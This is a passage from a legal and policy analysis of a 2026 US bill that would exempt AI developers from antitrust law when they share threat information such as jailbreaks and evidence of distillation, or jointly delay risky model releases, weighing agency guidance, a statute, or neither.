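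The shorter list of forbidden exchanges is harder to assess. Congress would have to relax the ban on "future competitive planning" somewhat, because a capability score for an unreleased model reveals a good deal about a company's plans. But the bill drops that ban entirely, which removes the clearest reason to delete the launch date from the draft email about a jailbreak. The sender would still have trouble showing a security purpose, since its rivals don't need the date to repair their own filters. A narrower amendment could have allowed capability results and kept the ban on launch dates, except in agreements notified to DOJ.

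Dropping the ban on customer lists makes more sense, because no one could then argue that a list of fraudulent accounts is a banned customer list. The bill also addresses a weakness in the 2015 exemption, which applies to state antitrust law only to the extent that the state law is consistent with federal law. Under the bill, a state law is consistent to the extent that it does not conflict with federal law. A state ban on all technical exchanges between competitors would be stricter than federal law, but a company could obey both, so the exemption would probably apply to the ban.

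The bill has no expiry date, so AI developers would avoid the repeated lapses of the 2015 Act, but Congress would have no set deadline for reviewing an exemption for a fast-changing industry. The bill still relies on the 2015 Act for its definitions of "antitrust laws" and "non-Federal entity". A court would probably keep applying those definitions after the Act expired, but copying them into the bill would remove the doubt.

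The protection for delays, the notice to DOJ and the special rule on injunctions would govern what companies do with their own products after they have talked, and have little to do with sharing information.

### Rivals that pool evidence of distillation

Suppose three developers exchange payment details, internet addresses and hashed prompts from a network of fraudulent accounts that they think a Chinese laboratory is using. Each developer closes the accounts it finds, and a reseller that loses access sues all three.

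The developers would first have to connect the accounts to a covered risk. The foreign-theft category may not apply, because it covers only a covered nation and the organisations it owns, controls or directs. A private Chinese company does not automatically fit, and the American developers may be unable to show who directs it. They would probably do better to rely on the category for unauthorised access, which the bill defines to include systematic querying "designed to distill, replicate, or reconstruct model capabilities", whoever is responsible. They would then need to show that the copying created a substantial risk of one of the other harms. This would be fairly easy if the copied model was good at hacking and the copier planned to let anyone download it, but much harder if the model's main strength was writing advertisements.

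The developers would also have to prove their purpose, and a plaintiff would probably concentrate on this requirement because stopping distillation also protects the developers' income. The plaintiff would look for a message in which a sales executive complained about cheap imitators. The developers could answer that the extra income was only a side effect of a security measure. The bill does not say how to treat a company that wants both results, as nearly every company using it would. Even the office of Senator Adam Schiff, one of the bill's sponsors, describes distillation as a threat to American investment and leadership in AI as well as to national security.

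Each developer would also need reasonable internal controls, such as letting only its abuse team see the pooled data. The bill doesn't specify what is reasonable, or whether a startup could do less than a large company.

Other problems would remain even if the developers proved all this:

- The protection for sharing does not permit a boycott. The developers should each decide separately whether to close an account, or else notify DOJ and argue that they were limiting the use of their models.
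- Some of the closed accounts may belong to innocent customers, who could sue for breach of contract or under privacy law.
- If the copier turned out to be an American startup that had paid under its own name, the developers might find it hard to show any covered risk.

The bill would make this exchange legally safer than it is today, but less safe than the sponsors' emphasis on distillation suggests. It omits the 2015 Act's exclusion for conduct that merely breaches consumer terms of service, which would remove one of the plaintiff's better arguments.

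### Rivals that hold back a model with strong cyber capabilities

In the second case, two developers each have a new model that can find and exploit software flaws better than most experts. They agree that for 90 days they will offer these models only to selected companies that defend important networks.

Just Security explains why a developer might not restrict a release alone. A limited release gives defenders time to repair their systems and keeps the model away from laboratories that would distil it. But those laboratories need access to only one of several comparable models, so a single developer that held back would lose sales without achieving much. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated that closed models were 4 to 7 months ahead of freely downloadable ones in cyber capabilities in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months in 2025. A 90-day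 restriction would lengthen that lead considerably if it delayed copying by the full 90 days.

Anthropic has already released Mythos as a limited preview, and OpenAI restricted its first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. But neither company made an agreement with a rival to limit its release.

Under the bill, the two developers would have to notify DOJ before the restriction began. If someone sued, they would have to prove that they had agreed in good faith and for the exclusive purpose of reducing the risk. Test results would help their defense, especially results showing what an attacker could do with the models. Evidence that one developer's model was not ready for sale would weaken it, because that developer would have had a commercial reason to want its rival to wait. The bill requires each company to prove its own good faith, but leaves open whether an honest company keeps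 its protection if its partner had another motive.

The companies would not have to show that the delay was proportionate. A court applying the rule of reason would ask whether customers lost more than they gained, but under the bill only the purpose matters. A one-year restriction that reduced the risk very slightly could qualify. The best safeguard against this is indirect. A judge may suspect that companies which accept a long delay for a small gain in safety have another purpose.

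The bill's ban on price-fixing and dividing markets applies only to the protection for sharing, not to the protection for delays. Price-fixing would still be unprotected, because a price is not a limit on a model's release or development. Dividing a market is harder to rule out. Suppose one developer agreed to stop training models for biology and another agreed to stop training them for network security, each citing the risk of weapons. Their agreement would limit development, but it would also end competition between them in both fields. They would have to prove a security purpose, but no other provision would exclude the agreement. Extending the ban to the protection for delays, with an exception for the delay itself, would close this gap.

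The Attorney General could also ask a court to stop the 90-day restriction, even if the developers had acted honestly. To defeat their immunity, the government would have to show that the restriction was reasonably likely to increase covered risks overall. It might argue that thousands of hospitals and small companies could have used the models to repair their systems, while foreign laboratories kept working. The developers would reply that criminals would have used the models too. Neither side could prove much about the future, so the outcome would depend heavily on how much the judge trusted each side's experts.

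Only the Attorney General could use this argument. A customer could not defeat the defence by arguing that the delay had made everyone less safe. Customers might not know that the companies had made an agreement, because DOJ would have to keep the notice confidential. Confidentiality protects sensitive plans but removes one of the usual checks on a cartel. It also creates a drafting problem, because the bill allows the notice to be "used solely" for injunction proceedings by the Attorney General, but a company sued by a customer would need it to show that it had met the conditions.

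Finally, the agreement would bind only the companies that joined it. A third developer with an equally capable model could release it on the first day. Foreign competition authorities could also investigate, since the bill changes only American law and these companies sell their models worldwide.

Just Security suggests a milder use for the same protection. A June executive order called for a voluntary 30-day government review of new frontier models, though earlier reports had mentioned a possible 90 days. Several developers might be willing to wait longer if their rivals did too, and the bill would let them agree to do so. Such a restriction would be easier to defend because government testers would have a specific task to complete during the delay.

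### Who wrote the bill, and the case for it

Senators Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. Representatives Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, and George Whitesides, a California Democrat, led it in the House.

In *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, a one-page summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office, the sponsors base their case mainly on foreign distillation attacks and cite Anthropic's figures. They argue that AI developers see these attacks first, but that legal uncertainty discourages developers from working together on threat assessments, testing and safeguards. They add that the law already protects cyber threat sharing but has no equivalent for AI.

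This is a good argument for protecting sharing, but the summary barely covers the rest of the bill. Its list of what companies could do mentions only information and assistance. Coordinated action appears in the column of restrictions, where the sponsors write that companies must notify DOJ in advance. The same column says that boycotts and market allocation stay illegal, but not that the bill's text applies this rule only to sharing. The longer press release does describe coordinated delays. It also claims that the bill "tracks" the 2015 Act, which is roughly true of the sharing provision but untrue of the one on delays.

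The sponsors named 14 supporting organisations, including the Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the health sector's ISAC. Google was the only frontier developer among them, and its representative welcomed the chance to collaborate on "much-needed standards and benchmarks". Companies could develop a shared test under the protection for sharing, but they would have to notify DOJ if they agreed not to release any model that failed it, because that agreement would be a limit on release.

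Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that supports the bill, argued that if companies can coordinate without legal risk, "they lose the excuse for staying silent". His argument works even if antitrust law was never the main obstacle, because an exemption would show whether developers had been using the law to avoid helping their competitors. But the bill would not remove all legal risk, so a reluctant company could still cite the burden of proof.

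The Law Reform Institute, which advised the bill's sponsors, developed its own proposal in 2025 and has endorsed the bill. Its staff argue in Just Security that the existing routes are poorly suited to AI research. For example, the notification procedure for joint research generally requires a formal contract, which researchers who have just found a dangerous flaw are unlikely to have. The staff also claim that the bill's safeguards make abuse "highly unlikely". That seems reasonable for sharing, where dishonest companies would risk triple damages and have little to gain, but it is less convincing for delays, which can be very profitable for a company that is behind.

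### Progress in Congress and the defence bill

The House version, H.R. 9914, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), went to the Judiciary Committee on the day its sponsors introduced it. Supporters had already tried a quicker route through the annual defence bill. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 17 September that senators "had secured" a narrow exemption for AI companies in that bill earlier in the year. The phrase "had secured" suggests that they later lost it, and the headline uses only the weaker word "sought".

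The public text of the Senate's defence bill doesn't make clear whether it includes an antitrust exemption. The Armed Services Committee completed the bill in closed session and reported it on 15 June, more than five weeks before Schiff and Banks introduced their own bill. The table of contents in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) lists more than a dozen sections on AI, but no heading mentions antitrust. An exemption could still be in a section with a more general title.

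H.R. 9914 cites section 1501 of title 6 of the U.S. Code for its borrowed definitions. The official list of laws cited in the defence bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 4784* (2026), does not include that section, so the June text probably did not contain H.R. 9914 word for word. The list does include section 1503, which contains the 2015 antitrust clause. The committee may have included a shorter exemption linked to that clause, or cited the section for one of its many other provisions.

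Neither chamber's version had become law by the end of July. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) records that the House passed its defence bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. In the Senate, a vote to begin debate had failed on 14 July. Negotiators worked on a joint text in the autumn. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported on 1 December that members were still trying to add limits on chip exports to the final version. The four proposals it lists all concern exports, and none is the 2026 bill.

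As of early December, no AI antitrust exemption had become law through the defence bill, and nobody had publicly confirmed that negotiators were still considering one. The politics had also become more difficult since July. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that AI companies had asked for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together. The administration's hostile response could make members of Congress more wary of the bill's provision on delays.

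If Congress does not act before its term ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a Congress where Democrats control both chambers. Whitesides and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican who cosponsored the House version, are two of the three leaders of a new House caucus on AI safety that plans to help write and advance AI bills.

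## Is agency guidance enough, is a statute needed, or neither?

For exchanges of threat information, agency guidance would probably answer most legal doubts, and a statute would mainly add protection against private lawsuits. Guidance can do very little for agreements to slow development, because agencies cannot make an unlawful agreement lawful. Public debate often covers both kinds of cooperation at once, so an objection to a joint slowdown can look like an objection to sharing a warning about a jailbreak.

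### What Amodei's waiver would cover

Much of the confusion comes from Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators lasting access to its work, much like that of employees.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
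3. Democratic governments seek a similar understanding with authoritarian ones.

Holland & Knight quote a footnote in which Amodei suggested "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for anyone else, which raises no antitrust problem when a company does it alone. The global step is a matter for governments. The request for a waiver therefore concerns agreements between developers, some of which Amodei called "legally challenging".

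His request for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations did not specify what the companies would discuss, and commentators have interpreted it differently. PYMNTS, a business news site summarising a report in The Hill, describes a waiver that would let developers write safety standards together. Miller describes one that would let them discuss joint limits on the pace of development. According to Holland & Knight, the limits could apply to the computing power used in training, or to the use of AI to improve AI. Developers might also agree on checkpoints. For example, a model that could break into computer systems at a certain rate would have to pass agreed safety checks before its developer trained it further.

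The 2014 statement does not support any of these limits, because it concerns information about attacks, and an agreement to use less computing power is an agreement about output. Companies could discuss pace without reaching an agreement, but they would be telling one another their future plans, which a plaintiff could use as evidence that they had agreed.

Government mediation would protect the companies much less than an antitrust waiver would. An official in the room might keep the discussion away from prices, and DOJ would find it awkward to sue over a meeting the government had arranged. But customers could still sue unless Congress granted a waiver.

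Some critics have misapplied the 2014 statement in the opposite direction. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, a Reuters report, says several experts answered Amodei by pointing to the agencies' past approval of cybersecurity sharing. This is a good answer to a developer that wants to share a jailbreak, but not to one that wants to agree with its rivals to train more slowly.

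The legal problem with slowing down together predates Amodei's essay. Felstead discusses OpenAI's charter, in which OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level AI first. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but it could hardly assist a rival without the rival's consent, so carrying out the promise might require an agreement to restrict output. The legal risk is remote for now because the charter does not define which projects would qualify.

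### The agencies' unfinished inquiry

The joint inquiry that DOJ and the FTC opened in February 2026 could produce guidance on both subjects. The agencies asked the public which technologies would benefit from new guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and which technological changes the guidelines should account for. The comment period closed in May. In July, AI Central reported that the agencies had not replaced the guidelines they withdrew in 2024.

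Perfil reports that in September Stanley Woodward of DOJ raised the possibility of updating the 2014 statement for AI. He also said that no AI company had contacted his office, although several of their leaders had publicly asked for relief. By 7 October, according to Koenig, AI companies had approached both federal regulators and Congress. But they were asking for a broad exemption to cover a coordinated slowdown, far more than DOJ could give in a business review letter.

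The agencies do not appear to have issued any guidance, business review letter or advisory opinion on AI safety by early December 2026. The indirect evidence is that contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's antitrust panel, whose views were published on 17 November, still discussed all three as things the agencies might provide. DOJ could be considering a request that it has not announced.

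### The case for guidance

The best argument for guidance is that most exchanges of threat information are probably lawful already. If so, developers need an official explanation that their lawyers can cite rather than a statute. The agencies could issue that guidance without a vote in Congress and revise it as the technology changes.

Felstead wants the agencies to restore and update the 2000 guidelines, adding explicit safe harbours for AI safety research. The agencies would state that they will judge good-faith research under the rule of reason rather than treat it as illegal per se. He considers legislation the "cleanest" solution but guidance the more immediate one. He sees some chance that the agencies will act, because FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson voted against withdrawing the old guidelines.

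The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market research and advocacy organisation, made a similar request. Its submission to the inquiry, *CEI Comments on Collaboration Guidelines Request for Information*, asks for safe harbours covering both AI safety and cybersecurity, and for an update to the 2014 statement. It argues that companies that can reduce risks together will give the government less reason to regulate them heavily. It also points out that the agencies said their withdrawal of the 2000 guidelines did not affect the 2014 statement. An update would therefore build on a policy that the agencies deliberately kept.

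Most contributors to the Chamber's panel also opposed an exemption but saw value in guidance. One preferred guidance because the agencies can easily amend or withdraw it once it is no longer useful. Another wanted the agencies to respond promptly to requests for business review letters and FTC advisory opinions, which could set limits as well as reassure those who asked.

The Chamber, however, asked the panel whether competitors may agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities, not whether they may share threat information. Contributors who would trust ordinary antitrust law to deal with a slowdown would presumably also trust it to deal with a jailbreak warning, but they did not say so. The Chamber represents businesses and chose the contributors, and it does not say how many gave each answer.

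The main objection to relying on guidance is that the most likely opponents could still sue. A favourable policy statement would not have stopped the subscribers who sued four AI companies in September. Mondaq similarly warns that private litigants may try to punish AI companies for safety measures that the enforcers accept. The agencies' freedom to withdraw guidance is also a weakness as well as a strength. They withdrew the 2000 guidelines after 24 years without replacing them.

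This reply is weaker for threat information than for other forms of cooperation. A customer who sued over a shared jailbreak would have to show that sharing it had harmed competition. Guidance explaining why such sharing usually does no harm could help a judge to dismiss the case, though it would not bind the judge. The defendants would have to pay for their lawyers, but they would have a good chance of winning early.

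The agencies could explain how antitrust law applies to a slowdown in AI development, but they could not change the law. They could still usefully warn developers about discussing pace. For example, they might say that developers may compare safety research as long as they keep their timetables private.

### What a 2014-style statement for AI would have to say

The Competitive Enterprise Institute's comment identifies the most obvious gap in the 2014 statement, which does not discuss jailbreaks, data poisoning or other ways of getting around an AI model's safeguards. The FMF's members already share such information, so a new statement could begin by approving it. The comments filed in the inquiry suggest some of the other contents, and the differences between AI and cybersecurity suggest the rest:

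- **Definitions.** The institute suggests using existing technical documents. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, published a taxonomy of attacks on machine-learning systems in March 2025. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had published a guide to collaboration on AI security two months earlier. With shared definitions, a company's lawyers and engineers could more easily agree on what the statement covered.
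- **The meaning of safety.** The institute wants the safe harbour to include model drift, meaning a gradual change in how a model behaves, and hallucinations, which are false answers that a model presents as fact. This seems too broad. Customers pay for accurate answers, so rivals could describe much of their ordinary product development as work on hallucinations. A statement limited to attacks and severe harms would be easier to defend.
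- **Capability results.** The institute does not discuss scores from unreleased models, although they raise the hardest questions. The agencies could approve the sharing of tests, and of warnings that leave out the scores, and say that they will judge exchanges of the scores themselves case by case.
- **Distillation.** Michael Kratsios of the White House has promised to help companies coordinate better against foreign distillation, according to the institute. The agencies could say that developers may exchange evidence of fraud and compare technical defences, as long as each decides for itself whom to serve. This would address the conversation that the FMF's members have reportedly avoided.
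- **Conduct that gets no protection.** Alden Abbott, a former general counsel of the FTC, filed his own comment, which the institute quotes. He would exclude bare agreements on prices, output, wages or customers, as well as restraints that have nothing to do with the collaboration's legitimate aims. He would also exclude exchanges of competitively sensitive information that the collaboration does not need.
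- **Membership.** Abbott would deny protection to rules that keep companies out without a technical or investment-based reason. An AI exchange could meet this test by requiring members to store jailbreaks securely, but probably not by admitting only the largest developers.

Abbott was writing about collaboration in general, and his strongest argument is about joint research, where companies can share costs and avoid duplicating work. His exclusions fit an exchange of safety information well, but the exclusion for unneeded information leaves the main difficulty unresolved, which is deciding what information is needed. Developers would argue that rivals need a capability score to understand a warning, and the agencies would have to decide how often that is true.

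A threshold based on market share would be less useful. AI Central reports that the ICLE, which also commented, recommended a 25 per cent threshold for research collaborations. The leading developers have the most to report, but an exchange that included just two or three of them might exceed that figure. Market share is also a poor guide to whether particular information is sensitive.

### The case for a statute

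Supporters of a statute point out that agency guidance binds neither private plaintiffs nor states. A company's lawyers may reasonably advise against an exchange that would improve security only slightly but carry even a remote risk of triple damages.

Case-by-case review does not solve this, because DOJ takes months to answer and a company may have to ask again if it later adds a new kind of information to its exchange. Felstead calls the procedure more onerous than general guidance, but suggests that DOJ could make it more attractive by inviting AI developers to apply.

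Felstead has proposed two ways for Congress to act. First, it could add an AI clause to the 2015 Act or copy that act's exemption into a new law. Second, it could amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which excludes agreements that restrict output, to cover them if the companies can show that the agreements reduce a risk. The process would have to be transparent, limited in time and open to review, and Congress could restrict the process to particular triggers, such as a newly discovered vulnerability.

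That amendment would be a more cautious way to permit a slowdown than the 2026 bill, which doesn't limit how long a delay can last. But courts would still apply the rule of reason, and under *Professional Engineers* they don't count safety gains that come from competing less. Unless Congress told courts to count those gains, the companies would get a full hearing but probably still lose.

Contributors to the Chamber's panel gave several reasons for Congress not to legislate. One expected that a single exemption for every situation would be incoherent and bad for competition. Another feared that technology would make the rules obsolete and that short-term politics would influence them. The 2015 Act partly supports the worry about technology, because Congress wrote its definitions for attacks on computers, and a decade later they fit many jailbreaks poorly.

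The 2015 Act also weakens the claim that a statute offers more lasting certainty. Its exemption gives companies stronger protection than the agencies' 2014 statement, but the exemption has lapsed twice since September 2025, while the statement has remained in place.

As a middle course between guidance and a new statute, the agencies could state publicly that they read the 2015 Act to cover jailbreaks that help users attack computer networks. Courts might find that reading persuasive. The FTC did something similar in January 2025, when it issued a policy statement on how it read an existing antitrust exemption for workers who organise. But Mondaq cites that statement as an example of the disputes that follow when an agency tries to widen an exemption. The agencies also could not extend the 2015 Act to cover biological weapons.

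### The case for neither

Jonathan Kanter, who led DOJ's Antitrust Division under President Biden, thinks legitimate collaboration on safety and security needs no exemption "because the antitrust laws don't prohibit that kind of work". In remarks Mondaq quotes, he adds that AI companies don't have to coordinate to deliver safe products. The best version of his argument is that an exemption has drawbacks even when the conduct it covers is harmless. It may shelter conduct Congress never intended to protect, and it implies that similar cooperation outside its terms is unlawful.

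Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC in the same period, said that existing laws can already deal with dangerous or defective products and contain no exemption for AI. On this view, the way to make AI developers careful is to hold each of them responsible for its own product. That could give developers a strong reason to fix a known jailbreak, but it gives them less reason to warn one another, and fear of liability may make them more reluctant to admit a flaw.

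Kanter is probably right about the law on threat sharing, but a company lawyer may want more than a former official's opinion in a podcast interview. Kanter and Khan were also in charge when their agencies withdrew the 2000 guidelines, which were the main official explanation of the law. That withdrawal makes it hard to tell companies that the law is clear.

Ferguson, the current FTC chairman, is worried about newcomers. According to the Indian Express, he said that when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together, "all of my alarm bells go off". Large companies can afford to comply with regulation more easily than startups can, and an exemption could let those companies agree on how to meet the rules. He was giving a personal opinion and said President Trump would set the government's AI policy.

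His view of the market helps explain the concern. In August he called competition among language model developers "pretty ferocious", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). He cited almost weekly releases and said the cost of building a competitive model seemed to be falling. If newcomers can still catch up, a barrier to entry would do more damage than in a market that a few companies already control.

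This is a serious objection to a package of licensing rules and joint limits on development. It is much weaker against an exchange of jailbreaks, which does not burden outsiders and can help them if they are allowed to join. Ferguson also does not oppose guidance, since he complained about the withdrawal of the guidelines and his agency took part in the inquiry.

Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, argued that a small group of companies with similar commercial interests should not write the rules for AI under an antitrust waiver. Cohere competes with those companies, so it has an interest in the outcome, but it would also be among the first to suffer if they set standards that favored themselves. His objection is about who makes the rules, so open membership would not fully answer it if the largest developers still controlled the exchange.

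Townhall's opinion column *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) quotes a blunter objection from David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, who told the companies to stop pretending that they need to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* similarly argues that a slowdown combined with regulation would protect Anthropic and other established developers from newer ones.

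In the Washington Monthly article *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse", but they also propose a way to structure safety talks in the meantime.

The table shows what each critic is objecting to. None of them is objecting to the exchange of threat information.

| Critic | Target of the objection | View of sharing threat information |
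|---|---|---|
| Kanter | An exemption that could shelter a cartel | Existing law already allows it |
| Khan | The idea that AI falls outside existing law | Not addressed in the quoted remark |
| Ferguson | Regulation combined with an exemption | Not addressed |
| Gomez | Leading developers writing the rules behind a waiver | Not addressed |
| Sacks | Suspending antitrust law | Not addressed |
| Hanley and Rao | The request for an exemption | Propose a structure for safety talks |
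| Most of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce panel | An exemption for a joint slowdown | Not asked |

The critics have not addressed an exemption limited to threat information, and they might oppose one. Kanter would presumably call it unnecessary. But a legislator who cites Ferguson or Sacks against such an exemption would be using an argument about a different proposal.

OpenAI's Chris Lehane, who saw no need for a waiver to discuss safety, compared the companies' talks to airlines helping one another with safety. The comparison works for sharing information, because airlines can warn one another about a faulty part without agreeing on how many flights to offer. A joint slowdown would be more like an agreement on the number of flights.

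### Slowing down by law instead of by agreement

Instead of seeking an antitrust exemption, those who want slower development could ask Congress to order it, which would make an agreement among developers unnecessary. One contributor to the Chamber's panel preferred this approach, arguing that the major developers had already shown they lack the incentives to protect the public.

In his September essay, quoted by the American Conservative, Amodei called regulation of all US frontier companies the most effective way to pace AI development, since it would also cover those that would not cooperate voluntarily. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) set out principles for such legislation. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, the government could block models it considered unsafe, and developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using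 a powerful new model to build its successor.

A compulsory wait would bind every developer the law covers, whereas an exemption would only allow willing developers to agree to wait. It would also leave the decision to elected officials instead of competitors, which answers part of Gomez's complaint. It would not satisfy Ferguson, because the rules could still be harder on startups. Others think a compulsory wait is too weak. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wants to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control.

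Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend). If Anthropic made that decision alone, Section 1 does not apply to it. Announcing the delay is slightly riskier, because the subscribers already cite public statements by the heads of AI companies in their lawsuit as evidence of a pact. But the announcement also informed customers and the public, which a private message to rivals would not have done.
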